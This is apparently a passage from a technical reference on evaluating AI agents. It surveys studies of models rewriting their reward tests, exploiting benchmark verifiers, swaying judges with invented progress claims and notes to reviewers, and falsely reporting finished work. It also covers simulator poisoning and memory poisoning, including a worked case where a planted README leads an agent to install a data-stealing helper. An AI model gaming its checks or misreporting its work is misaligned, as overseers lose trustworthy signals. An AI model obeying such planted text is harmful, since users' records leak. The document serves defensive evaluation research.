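In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models permission to rewrite the tests that determined their reward. The models were learning to solve programming problems, and nothing in the prompt told them to use the permission. Both tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps, but usually failed because their solutions didn't pass the rewritten tests either. After about 10 steps they went back to solving the problems. This rarely earned a reward, and after about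 25 steps they returned to rewriting, now with tests that any solution would pass. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

One of the models kept solving the easier problems honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, still went back to rewriting tests. An evaluator who uses only easy tasks may therefore miss the test rewriting. Both models turned to rewriting sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update.

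Wu and Tang acknowledge that production systems don't usually give an agent this permission, and that withholding it is simple. But protecting the test file is not enough if the verifier runs in the agent's workspace, because the tests also rely on libraries, settings and other programs there that the agent may be able to change.

### How common are exploitable verifiers?

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They instructed three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. The models could not see the verifier's code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a language-model judge classed 3,632 as hacks. These came from 409 tasks, or 22% of those audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely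 use to compare leading models, 47 of the 89 tasks had at least one exploit.

Some of the exploits took advantage of incomplete checks. One task was to write a script that identifies failing disks from their diagnostic data. An agent passed with a script that ignored the data and guessed each disk's health from the file name. Many tasks also had several unrelated flaws, so fixing one would have left the others exploitable.

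The 22% figure measures how many tasks an attacker can exploit when told to try, not how often a model would cheat unprompted. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had reported a hack, and found a real hack in each. Even if those 49 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the judge's reports could still be wrong. The check also didn't cover hacks that the judge mistook for honest work.

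Commercial training has similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of the environments. The faults ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 22%. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

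### Isolating the verifier, then attacking and repairing it

Zeng and colleagues' defence starts by separating the verifier from the agent, then uses one model to look for exploits and another copy of it to repair them:

1. The system runs a known solution in a disposable workspace and records which files it changes. This gives a first list of the files that the verifier needs.
2. It copies only the listed files from the agent's workspace into a fresh sandbox that holds the verifier.
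3. An attacking model, which can read the verifier's code, gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task.
4. If an attack works, a fixing model changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files.
5. The system accepts the change only if it passes three checks. A reviewer must find that the change preserves the task's requirements, all saved honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must complete the task from the original instructions alone.
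6. The attacker then starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

For the accounting agent, the list should include the export code but exclude the tests, so that any tests the policy had edited would be left out. The first list is deliberately broad and often covers the whole project. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, this allowed an agent's own tests to replace the real ones. The loop narrowed the list to a single file, then found and closed several other routes in later rounds.

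Isolation can't prevent every exploit, because the verifier often has to run the code it is judging. Even with isolation, some submissions to KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards programs for running quickly, behaved correctly while the verifier checked their answers but took shortcuts while it timed them.

The three checks keep the repairs from blocking honest work. In one task, all 11 saved solutions still passed after a repair, but the repair's list of files left out one that a new honest solution needed. The new solver failed, and the fixing model then added the file. When solving tasks honestly, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 91.2% of the time with all three checks in place and 71.2% with none. Removing only one check lowered the rate by at most 3.6 points, and that drop came from no longer replaying saved solutions.

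The method is cheap, at roughly $1.45 in recorded model charges per Terminal Bench task. But if the new solver can't complete a task, the system can't accept any repair to that task. The solver was GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those used in the final tests, so the method may be unable to repair the hardest tasks. Wu and Tang's results suggest that a policy's incentive to cheat is also strongest on these tasks.

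### What the attacker knows

The final tests covered 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. The "hints" described publicly known exploits but did not include the verifier's code.

| State of the tasks | Honest solving | Attack without help | Attack with hints | Attack with the verifier's code |
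|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Verifier separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The defence cut successful attacks by 83% when the attacker had no help, but by only 36% when the attacker could read the verifier's code. In the second case, at least one of the three attempts still succeeded on 71.6% of tasks. A result is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies what the attacker could read, which belongs under access in the six-field threat model.

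Hints made attacks more successful on the original tasks but less successful after separation, probably because they directed Opus 5 towards routes that separation had closed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best-informed attacker in a finite test will produce the highest failure rate, and should test attackers with several levels of knowledge.

Letting the attacking model see the verifier's code also helps the defender. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code during the repair rounds, the finished verifiers did much worse, and Opus 5, given the code, succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts to attack them. The accounting agent's verifier is worth testing with its code visible even if the policy will never have permission to read it, because the policy may have seen a public benchmark's code during earlier training or may infer parts of the verifier from many rewarded attempts. The agents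 in the Hugging Face incident searched for information about their verifier.

### How often do language-model judges accept bad work?

Judges can be fairly accurate when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 records of agents operating phones. Judges chosen for their performance on other benchmarks were right 85.7 to 92.1% of the time on four new benchmarks.

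A judge that is about 90% accurate can still give many undeserved rewards if the agent usually fails. Suppose the accounting agent fixes 20% of faults, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad fixes and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The judge correctly accepts 18% of attempts and wrongly accepts 8%, so about 31% of passes are undeserved.

Training can make this much worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the reference answers, and train on those verdicts. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, based on an exact match with the reference answers, stayed at about 20%.

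If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, the judge overstates success by

(1 − a)f − am.

This gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. With accuracy near 20%, the limit was about 79 percentage points and the observed gap was 74. When Zhou let the model reason first, it answered about 84% of questions correctly, and the gap was only 9 points. A judge is therefore most dangerous as a reward source on tasks that the policy usually fails.

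A panel of judge models from three developers still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though all the judges had to agree. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown cut false acceptance to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% for a judge merely told to recompute the answer. The method needs a judge that can solve the task, and on a programming benchmark it made the weakest judge worse. It also needs answers that a program can compare. A repair to the accounting program can take many forms, but a judge could calculate what the export for a given month should contain before looking at what the repaired program produces.

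Agents also influence judges through how they describe their own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of agents using websites, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Invented claims of progress raised false acceptance by 20 to 30 points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Changing only the tone usually added 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18. The judges in this experiment are now old, but agents can still try to influence judges through what they write. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

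A verifier can reward a false success even when the agent is not trying to mislead anyone. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that said they had finished a job when the database showed they had not. Advani scored five judges by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. When each method could flag 10% of cases for human review, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72%. The classifier did much worse in a type of business it had not been trained on, and a policy could probably learn to avoid the words it relies on.

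*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a test can make a judge look better than it is. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct customer-service records and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text as in the correct versions. Its apparent detection rates for these faults ranged from 34% to 76%, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct records. Similar instructions did not fix Advani's judges, perhaps because single faults inserted into scripted records are easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

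Making a judge stricter can cause it to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to teach models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At its default setting, one judge accepted 70 to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and models trained on its verdicts learned to answer everything. With a much stricter threshold, the judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model refused 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, though it had retained most of the answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. A judge that often rejects correct date calculations could likewise train the accounting agent to stop attempting them, and an evaluator who measured only false acceptance would see an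 improvement.

### When a judge also scores the experiment

Several of these studies use a language model's judgments as part of their ground truth. In Zeng and colleagues' final tests, an attack counted as successful only if it earned the required reward and GPT-5.6-Sol confirmed that it was a hack. GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the three attackers, so it judged its own attacks. Yue and Vance accepted an answer if it matched the answer key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved it, and people agreed with Sonnet on 93% of items. *Gaming the Judge* took some of its labels from GPT-5.

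A constant error rate in the judge would do little harm to a comparison between two verifiers. The greater danger is that repairs eliminate the obvious hacks and leave subtle ones that the judge tends to miss, which would exaggerate the improvement. If the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, missed one in five hacks on the repaired tasks, Opus 5's true hacking success rate without help would be 15.1% instead of 12.1%. The judge would have to miss about three in five for the repairs to have added nothing to separation, even if it caught every hack on the tasks that were only separated. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the repairs reduced hacking, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

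The evidence that judges fail is stronger because each study could check the judge's verdicts independently. Zhou used exact answers and program tests, Advani used the state of the database, and Mohammadi knew where every fault was. An evaluator of the accounting agent can similarly create exports whose correct contents are known in advance and keep them out of both training and the judge's prompt.

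### What does checking every action cost?

A verifier can also check each action before it runs, instead of only scoring the result. For the accounting agent, it might block a command that would send customer records outside the company. The policy then has to find another way to finish the task, and may fail.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, calls the burden of such checks the "verifier tax". Its main finding is that even when checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The survey rates the certainty of this finding "Very Low" because it rests on a single study that no one has replicated.

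That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small models on simulated airline and shop customer service, with the same model acting as both agent and verifier. In the table, "safe success" is the share of all tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and setting | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier | All successes without verifier | All successes with verifier |
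|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and was never lower with one, so these figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe success. Total success fell noticeably in only one of the four settings, by 3.4 points, which is within the reported uncertainty. The clearer drawback was extra computation, since systems with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

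The 94% figure covers only GPT-OSS-20B in the shop setting. Even there, nearly all of the model's completed tasks broke a rule, most often because the agent had invented a customer's details to get past an identity check. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether such details came from the company's records. They propose instead having a program reject any identifier that no earlier tool call had returned.

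Other systems in the survey suggest that a verifier's effect on task success depends on what happens after it finds a violation. Agent-C generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard, which estimates the risk of a future violation, cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65% while they still completed 80.4% of tasks. These systems used different tasks and models, so we can't tell from their results which design is best. For the accounting agent, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks with and without the verifier, and report safe successes, unsafe successes and failures separately.

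## What happens when the simulator is wrong or corrupted?

A simulator can predict what an action will do, so that a verifier can check the action before it runs. Developers also use simulators to train policies and to choose actions by comparing simulated outcomes. An error that is harmless in one use can be serious in another, so a threat model that lists the simulator as trusted should state how it is used.

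### The same error in three uses

Suppose the accounting agent has a simulator that predicts what commands will do to the repository. A clean-up command deletes temporary files and last year's exports, but the simulator predicts only the deletion of the temporary files.

If the policy trains in this simulator, it learns to use the command as an easy way to tidy up. This habit is stored in its weights and can appear in any later task, even after the developers replace the simulator. If the planner uses the simulator to look ahead, the error affects only decisions in which the command is an option. The agent then observes the real result and can change its plan, but that doesn't restore the exports. If the simulator certifies actions as safe, the wrong prediction allows the command to run, and the operator may have dropped other checks because they believed this one was enough.

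The uses also differ in which errors matter. Suppose the simulator understates the number of files each plan deletes by five. An agent that looks ahead still picks the same plan, because the order of the plans hasn't changed. Training that subtracts the group's average reward is also unaffected if each deleted file lowers the reward by the same amount. But a safety rule that allows at most three deletions would pass a plan that deletes eight. Errors that favour one plan over another do the most harm when looking ahead, and errors that the policy can find and repeat do the most harm in training.

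### How a small error grows

A simulator that is nearly right at each step can be badly wrong about a long episode. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. Run the same policy for H steps in the simulator and in the real environment, with rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the current state and action. The expected difference in total reward then has a simple limit:

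1. Both runs start in the same state, so the expected first reward is the same.
2. If we pair the runs so that they agree as often as possible, each step separates them with probability at most ε. The chance that they have separated before step t is therefore at most (t − 1)ε.
3. Once the runs have separated, their rewards can differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most (t − 1)ε.
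4. Adding the steps together gives ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 50 steps, the simulator's estimate of the total reward can be wrong by up to 12.25 out of a maximum of 50. Doubling H to 100 raises this limit to 49.5 out of 100, roughly twice the share of the maximum. If the simulator's estimate of each reward can also be wrong by up to δ, the limit rises by δH.

A planner that compares whole 50-step plans may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one, so its choice can fall short of the best by up to 24.5. Looking only three steps ahead limits the error in each plan's estimated value to 0.03 out of 3, and the planner can replan from the real state after every action. However, it then needs a separate estimate of what happens after the third step, which will have its own errors.

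The relevant figure for a safety check is the chance that the simulated and real runs separate at all. If they have up to a 1% chance of separating at each step, the total can reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over 50 steps. The check could therefore approve a plan that causes a forbidden event about 39% of the time, even though the simulator predicts no chance of one.

These figures are upper limits, and many errors are harmless or self-correcting. In practice, ε is hard to guarantee because it has to hold in every state the agent might reach. A low average error on ordinary episodes isn't enough, and a policy trained in the simulator may learn to reach the states where the simulator is least accurate.

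### How accurate are language models as simulators?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 single steps from 167 simulated software systems, such as a fund-management database. Each model received the current state, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. The correct answers came from running the real tool.

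The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99 to 100% of the time when the tool call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36 to 72% for a single change and 0 to 4% for five. It recovered somewhat for certain larger updates, mostly because these repeated one simple change many times, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. On steps that changed the state, letting the models reason first raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model from 10% to 19% but left GPT-5.4 at 22.7%.

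Some mistakes contradicted information in the prompt. One model replied that a task was already complete even though the state it had just received listed the task as in progress. Four models rejected valid wildlife records for invented reasons, and three of those four called latitudes such as 38.75 invalid.

A wrong state is hard to notice when the reply looks right. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong state predictions involving three or more changes came with exactly the correct reply. If the accounting agent trained in such a simulator, it might read "export saved" and continue, even though the simulated repository contained no export. The verifier could then penalise good work or reward bad work, depending on what the simulator had left out.

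The benchmark gives the model the correct state at every step, so it doesn't measure drift, the gradual loss of earlier changes over an episode. In ordinary use a simulator often has to work out the current state from the conversation, which adds another source of error. But the scoring is strict enough that a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure, and between 23 and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that didn't exist until the tool had run. Many of these errors would not affect an agent's reward, so the failure rates can't replace ε in the formula. The models tested are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

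A simulator's accuracy depends heavily on the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study in which models trained as simulators predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text worlds such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. The survey also describes simulators that a language model writes as programs, so the outcome of each step comes from running code instead of from a model's prediction. A program can still contain a wrong rule, but it applies the rule the same way every time, and people can inspect it.

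### When a policy adapts to its simulated user

A simulated user has no correct reply to check against, so errors are harder to define. Phan and colleagues' comparison showed that commercial models make easier users than people do. Training can widen such a gap, as Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *LOGIGEN* when they trained customer-service agents. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for another. Temperature controls how much the model's wording varies, so replies at 0.1 are predictable.

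The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after roughly 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, even though its training reward kept rising. The agent trained with more varied replies eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the first agent's score stayed stable.

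In LOGIGEN, a program calculates the reward by comparing the final database with a known target. This verifier was sound but did not prevent the problem, because the agent could reach the right database in a way that worked only with that customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints. Their curves don't distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the agent becomes worse at handling unfamiliar replies. An evaluator could tell the two apart by checking the conversations for information the customer should not have given away.

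The experiment also suggests caution about LOGIGEN's main result, a 79.5% success rate on the benchmark τ²-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, while GPT-4.1 played the customer for several of the other systems in the comparison.

An inexact simulator can still be useful for training, provided its errors don't change which behaviour earns more reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes Simia, in which a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and produces over 90,000 artificial steps from a handful of real examples. A related method, Simia-RL, trains agents by reinforcement learning on simulated feedback, and on one benchmark it beat training in the real environment. One benchmark is too little evidence to show how often a simulator's errors leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

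Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a policy model to write plans that score well under simulated regulations. The simulator, Gemini-3-flash, turned each plan into a set of actions, estimated their effects from written rules and calculated a score. To test whether the policy had learned what the simulator favors, Liu and colleagues showed it two plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. The policy could not reliably predict this. They take this as evidence that it was exploiting gaps in the regulations rather than quirks of the simulator.

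That inference is weak on its own, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the policy can predict the score. Other results in the same study support the conclusion better. Liu and colleagues had removed real loophole-closing amendments from 32 regulations, then checked whether the plans exploited those loopholes. Of the trained policy's plans, 91% matched a removed amendment, compared with 84% when the untrained model wrote the same number of plans. If training had mainly taught the policy to exploit the simulator, that share would probably have fallen. Gemini-3-flash also decided which plans matched, but it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

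### Two deliberate attacks

An attacker can corrupt the data a simulator learns from or alter the inputs to an unmodified simulator. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, an attack that corrupts the training data. *TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) presents an attack that alters the inputs. Both attacks target world models for simulated robots and games, and in both papers' main experiments the attacker has full access to the victim model's weights.

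| Field | SWAAP | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | The agent earns a lower return after fine-tuning | The agent earns a lower return with the patch than without it |
| Adversary | Someone who can edit the agent's logs | Someone who can alter the agent's camera image |
| Access | Reads the weights and training method; rewrites recorded next states | Reads the weights and planner; adds a patch to the image |
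| Timing | Before an update | During an episode |
| Budget | 10% of 5,000 recorded steps | One fixed patch, with a size ratio of 0.09 and pixel values limited to 64 |
| Trusted parts | Recorded actions and rewards, and the environment | Weights, training data and the environment |

In SWAAP, the attacker first searches for a false world model that stays close to the true one but leads the planner to bad choices. The attacker then alters the records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards the false one. The victim was TD-MPC2, a control system that compares 512 simulated futures, each three steps long, before it acts.

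On a task in which a simulated dog runs, the attack reduced the average return by 25%, from 637 to 478. Random changes to the same share of records reduced it only to 607. The world model's average prediction error during use rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%, so a small rise in average error can accompany a large loss in return if the new errors affect the planner's choices. The poisoned records were also hard to detect. In one test, a detector scored 0.86 against a careless version of the attack but 0.51 against the careful version, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard defence that discards suspicious records made the damage worse on a walking task, perhaps because it discarded good records.

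SWAAP did not always do more damage than random poisoning. When a simulated robot arm had to push an object, random changes cut the return from 1,784 to 1,476, while SWAAP cut it only to 1,641. Random changes also did slightly more damage when the arm had to stack cubes. Hu and colleagues chose settings that favoured stealth, and SWAAP did more damage when they relaxed those settings. Still, an evaluator who tests only the sophisticated attack may underestimate the damage from random corruption, including corruption from a faulty sensor.

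SWAAP changes the model's internal representation of each state, which is easier than forging a camera image that would produce the changed representation. A preliminary test with altered raw observations and a different victim suggests that the attack can transfer. Adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed weakened the attack but did not stop it. A threat model should therefore give both the number of corrupted records and their share of the total.

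Duan and colleagues call TRAP a backdoor, but in this reference's terms it is an attack on observations, because it leaves the weights and the training data unchanged. They optimise a patch to lower the predicted scores of the most promising futures, so that the planner picks a worse one. Their formula pastes the patch over the image, so the limit of 64 applies to the patch's own pixel values, not to how much the image changes. This matters when comparing the budget with other perturbation sets.

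Duan and colleagues attacked TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which uses imagined futures mainly to train its policy. The table shows the average drop in return.

| System and task | Random patch | TRAP patch |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, running cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| DreamerV3, running cheetah | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| TD-MPC2, walking figure | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3, walking figure | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3, Atari game Seaquest | 97.2% | 97.5% |

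The much larger drops for TD-MPC2 fit the idea that looking ahead gives the attacker a ranking to manipulate, although the two systems differ in other ways. In Seaquest any patch ruined the agent's play, so TRAP's optimisation added almost nothing.

The paper's attack success rates are less informative because Duan and colleagues count any drop in return as a success. By that standard, random patches counted as successful in 44 to 65% of episodes on the DreamerV3 tasks outside Atari, which is roughly what chance variation would produce. A failure condition such as losing at least half the return would separate real damage from noise. Blurring or compressing the image weakened the attack but did not eliminate it.

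Neither attack was designed to cause a particular harmful action, and neither involved a language model as the simulator. For the accounting agent, the closest equivalent to SWAAP would be false entries in the logs used to train the simulator, and the closest to TRAP would be a line in a README that makes the simulator predict a bad outcome for every good plan. Both attacks on the accounting agent are plausible, but these experiments don't show how often they would work.

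### What should a simulator guarantee?

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven properties that an attacker might break. The survey covers robots and vehicles, but most of the properties also apply to software. The examples below extend the list to the accounting agent.

| Property | What it requires | How the accounting agent's simulator could fail |
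|---|---|---|
| State integrity | The represented state matches the real one | It starts from last week's copy of the repository |
| Dynamics fidelity | Predicted futures follow the rules of the environment | It predicts a saved export after a command that saves nothing |
| Affordance correctness | The model knows which actions are possible and safe | It treats a protected file as editable |
| Constraint compliance | Predicted and real sequences of actions obey the rules | It proposes a plan that emails customer records to an outsider |
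| Trajectory-ranking integrity | Dangerous futures don't rank above safe ones | It scores deleting old exports above repairing the code |
| Uncertainty calibration | The model is not confidently wrong | It predicts the effect of an unfamiliar command with near certainty |
| Feedback provenance | People can trace and trust memory, logs and tool results | It learns from a log that anyone could have edited |

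SWAAP mainly attacks dynamics fidelity, through poor provenance, and TRAP attacks trajectory ranking. The list of seven properties fits simulated users less well. The predictable customer in LOGIGEN may have given reasonable answers every time, but its answers varied too little, and none of the properties requires variety. An evaluator also has to add thresholds, because a property such as "dynamics fidelity" doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

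Liu and colleagues warn of a "predictive safety illusion" when a world model serves as a safety check. A confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified, and people or policies may then rely on it more than on an unchecked action. This can easily happen when the prediction misses a side effect. In *EnvSimBench*, when models mispredicted an update that had three or more changes and included newly created items, they left out such items 68 to 79% of the time. If a command fixed the export but also created a public copy of the customer records, a check based on such a prediction could easily miss the copy.

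Repeated attempts raise the risk, as they do when a policy searches for an exploit. If the simulator wrongly clears 5% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, a planner that tries 20 dangerous plans has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. An evaluator who tested the check on one plan at a time would report a 5% error rate. Using the same simulator to choose and certify a plan is also risky because an error that makes the plan look attractive may also make it look safe.

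The evaluator should therefore measure how often the simulator approves dangerous plans, using plans that the real planner has selected. For the accounting agent, running commands in a disposable copy of the repository can replace many of the simulator's predictions. A copy can't show what happens after an email reaches a customer, so such actions need a fixed rule or a person's approval.

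## How does corrupted memory carry an attack forward?

A false record in memory can do harm long after the episode that produced it. In memory poisoning, the agent writes the record to memory and later reads it, which changes what the agent does. Prompt injection within one episode works only while the hostile text is in the model's context, but memory poisoning needs the text there only once, because the agent later retrieves the content from its own memory.

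*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) models the memory cycle with two functions, ρ for retrieval and U for updates. Let Mₜ be the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request and τₜ the full record of the session. Before the session, the system retrieves cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and adds it to the model's context. Afterwards it stores Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). An adversary who alters one tool result changes τₜ, and through it Mₜ. This may also change every later context, even if the adversary never acts again. The timing field of a threat model therefore needs to specify both when the adversary may act and how long the evaluator keeps looking for the failure.

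### Who writes the record and who suffers from it

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without having access to the memory store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which text that an agent reads can enter its long-term memory. The text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something, or resemble information the agent has standing instructions to save. It may survive when the agent summarizes a long session, especially if the attacker repeats it. The agent may also turn a completed task, including a step the attacker suggested, into a reusable procedure.

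When several people share a memory store, one ordinary user can plant a false record that harms another. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues studied this case in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), using an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker has a normal account and asks questions containing a false note, for instance that one patient's data now appear under another patient's number. The agent saves the exchange as an example. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, possibly weeks after the attacker has left, the agent may retrieve the example and return the second patient's data.

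Shared memory can also cause harm without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study cases where an agent misapplies one user's valid record to another user. Information can leak as well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred crystallography methods in a shared playbook. If a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work.

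### The life of one false record

Suppose everyone at a company uses the same accounting agent, with one shared memory. An outsider writes in a library's README that other projects fixed date errors by installing "date-helper" from the outsider's server.

1. **Creation.** The agent reads the README while repairing the monthly export. It does not install the helper, so a test of this episode alone finds no failure.
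2. **Storage.** At the end, the policy writes a lesson: "For date errors, install date-helper." The lesson leaves out the README, so it now looks like the agent's own experience.
3. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later, another user reports wrong dates on invoices. The request resembles the lesson, so memory supplies it.
4. **Use.** The policy installs the helper, which secretly copies customer records to the outsider. The policy also corrects the invoice code, and the hidden tests pass.
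5. **Storage of the outcome.** The policy writes a second lesson: "Installed date-helper, all tests passed." This is accurate, but it makes the false advice look proven, and it remains if someone deletes only the first lesson.

Dash and colleagues warn of the same feedback in agents that refine their own procedures, because these agents treat any step that ran without an error as validated. Yang and colleagues measured how often poisoned content spreads to new records. Depending on the memory system, 18 to 40% of the later sessions in which an agent retrieved poisoned content included a record that the agent had written or rewritten after the original attack.

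### How often does a false record change an action?

The early results came from conditions that favoured the attacker, because memory held few genuine records at the start. According to Sunil and colleagues, the 2025 MINJA attack used only ordinary queries, planted records more than 95% of the time and changed answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack with empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model.

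Later studies started with more realistic memory and still found high attack success rates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gave five agents a simulated working week of emails and meetings, then sent each a malicious email or calendar invitation. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, each starting from clean, genuine records.

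| Study | Memory before the attack | Agent stored the false content | Agent retrieved it later | It changed a later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Empty | Not separated from retrieval | 100% | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Six genuine records | Not separated from retrieval | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Torres and colleagues | Five working days | About 98% | About 94% with two of the four models | About 60% |
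| Chen and colleagues | Genuine records on related topics | 84.2% | 76.1% | 50.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, five memory systems | About 48 genuine conversations | 48 to 100% | 5 to 44% of later tasks | 0 to 5% of later tasks |

The studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so the rows are not a ranking. Torres and colleagues' 60% may be a share of retrievals rather than of all attempts. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both as a tested model and as the judge, although its judgments agreed with human labels about 91% of the time.

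The experiment by Sunil and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. It used one pair of patients and retrieved only the three records whose wording was closest to the question. The genuine records about the same patient were closer than the poisoned ones and displaced them. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from about 6% to 38%. An attacker can also word records so that the agent retrieves them, as Torres and colleagues did by rewording each email until it resembled the requests a user was likely to make. The accounting agent might hold thousands of records but only one about date errors.

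However, genuine history reduced retrieval and later harm for all five memory systems in Yang and colleagues' tests. For Letta, the share of later tasks affected fell from about 15% to zero. For Memora, only 5.3% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of the runs contained at least one such task. The second figure is more relevant to an operator who cares about any single leak.

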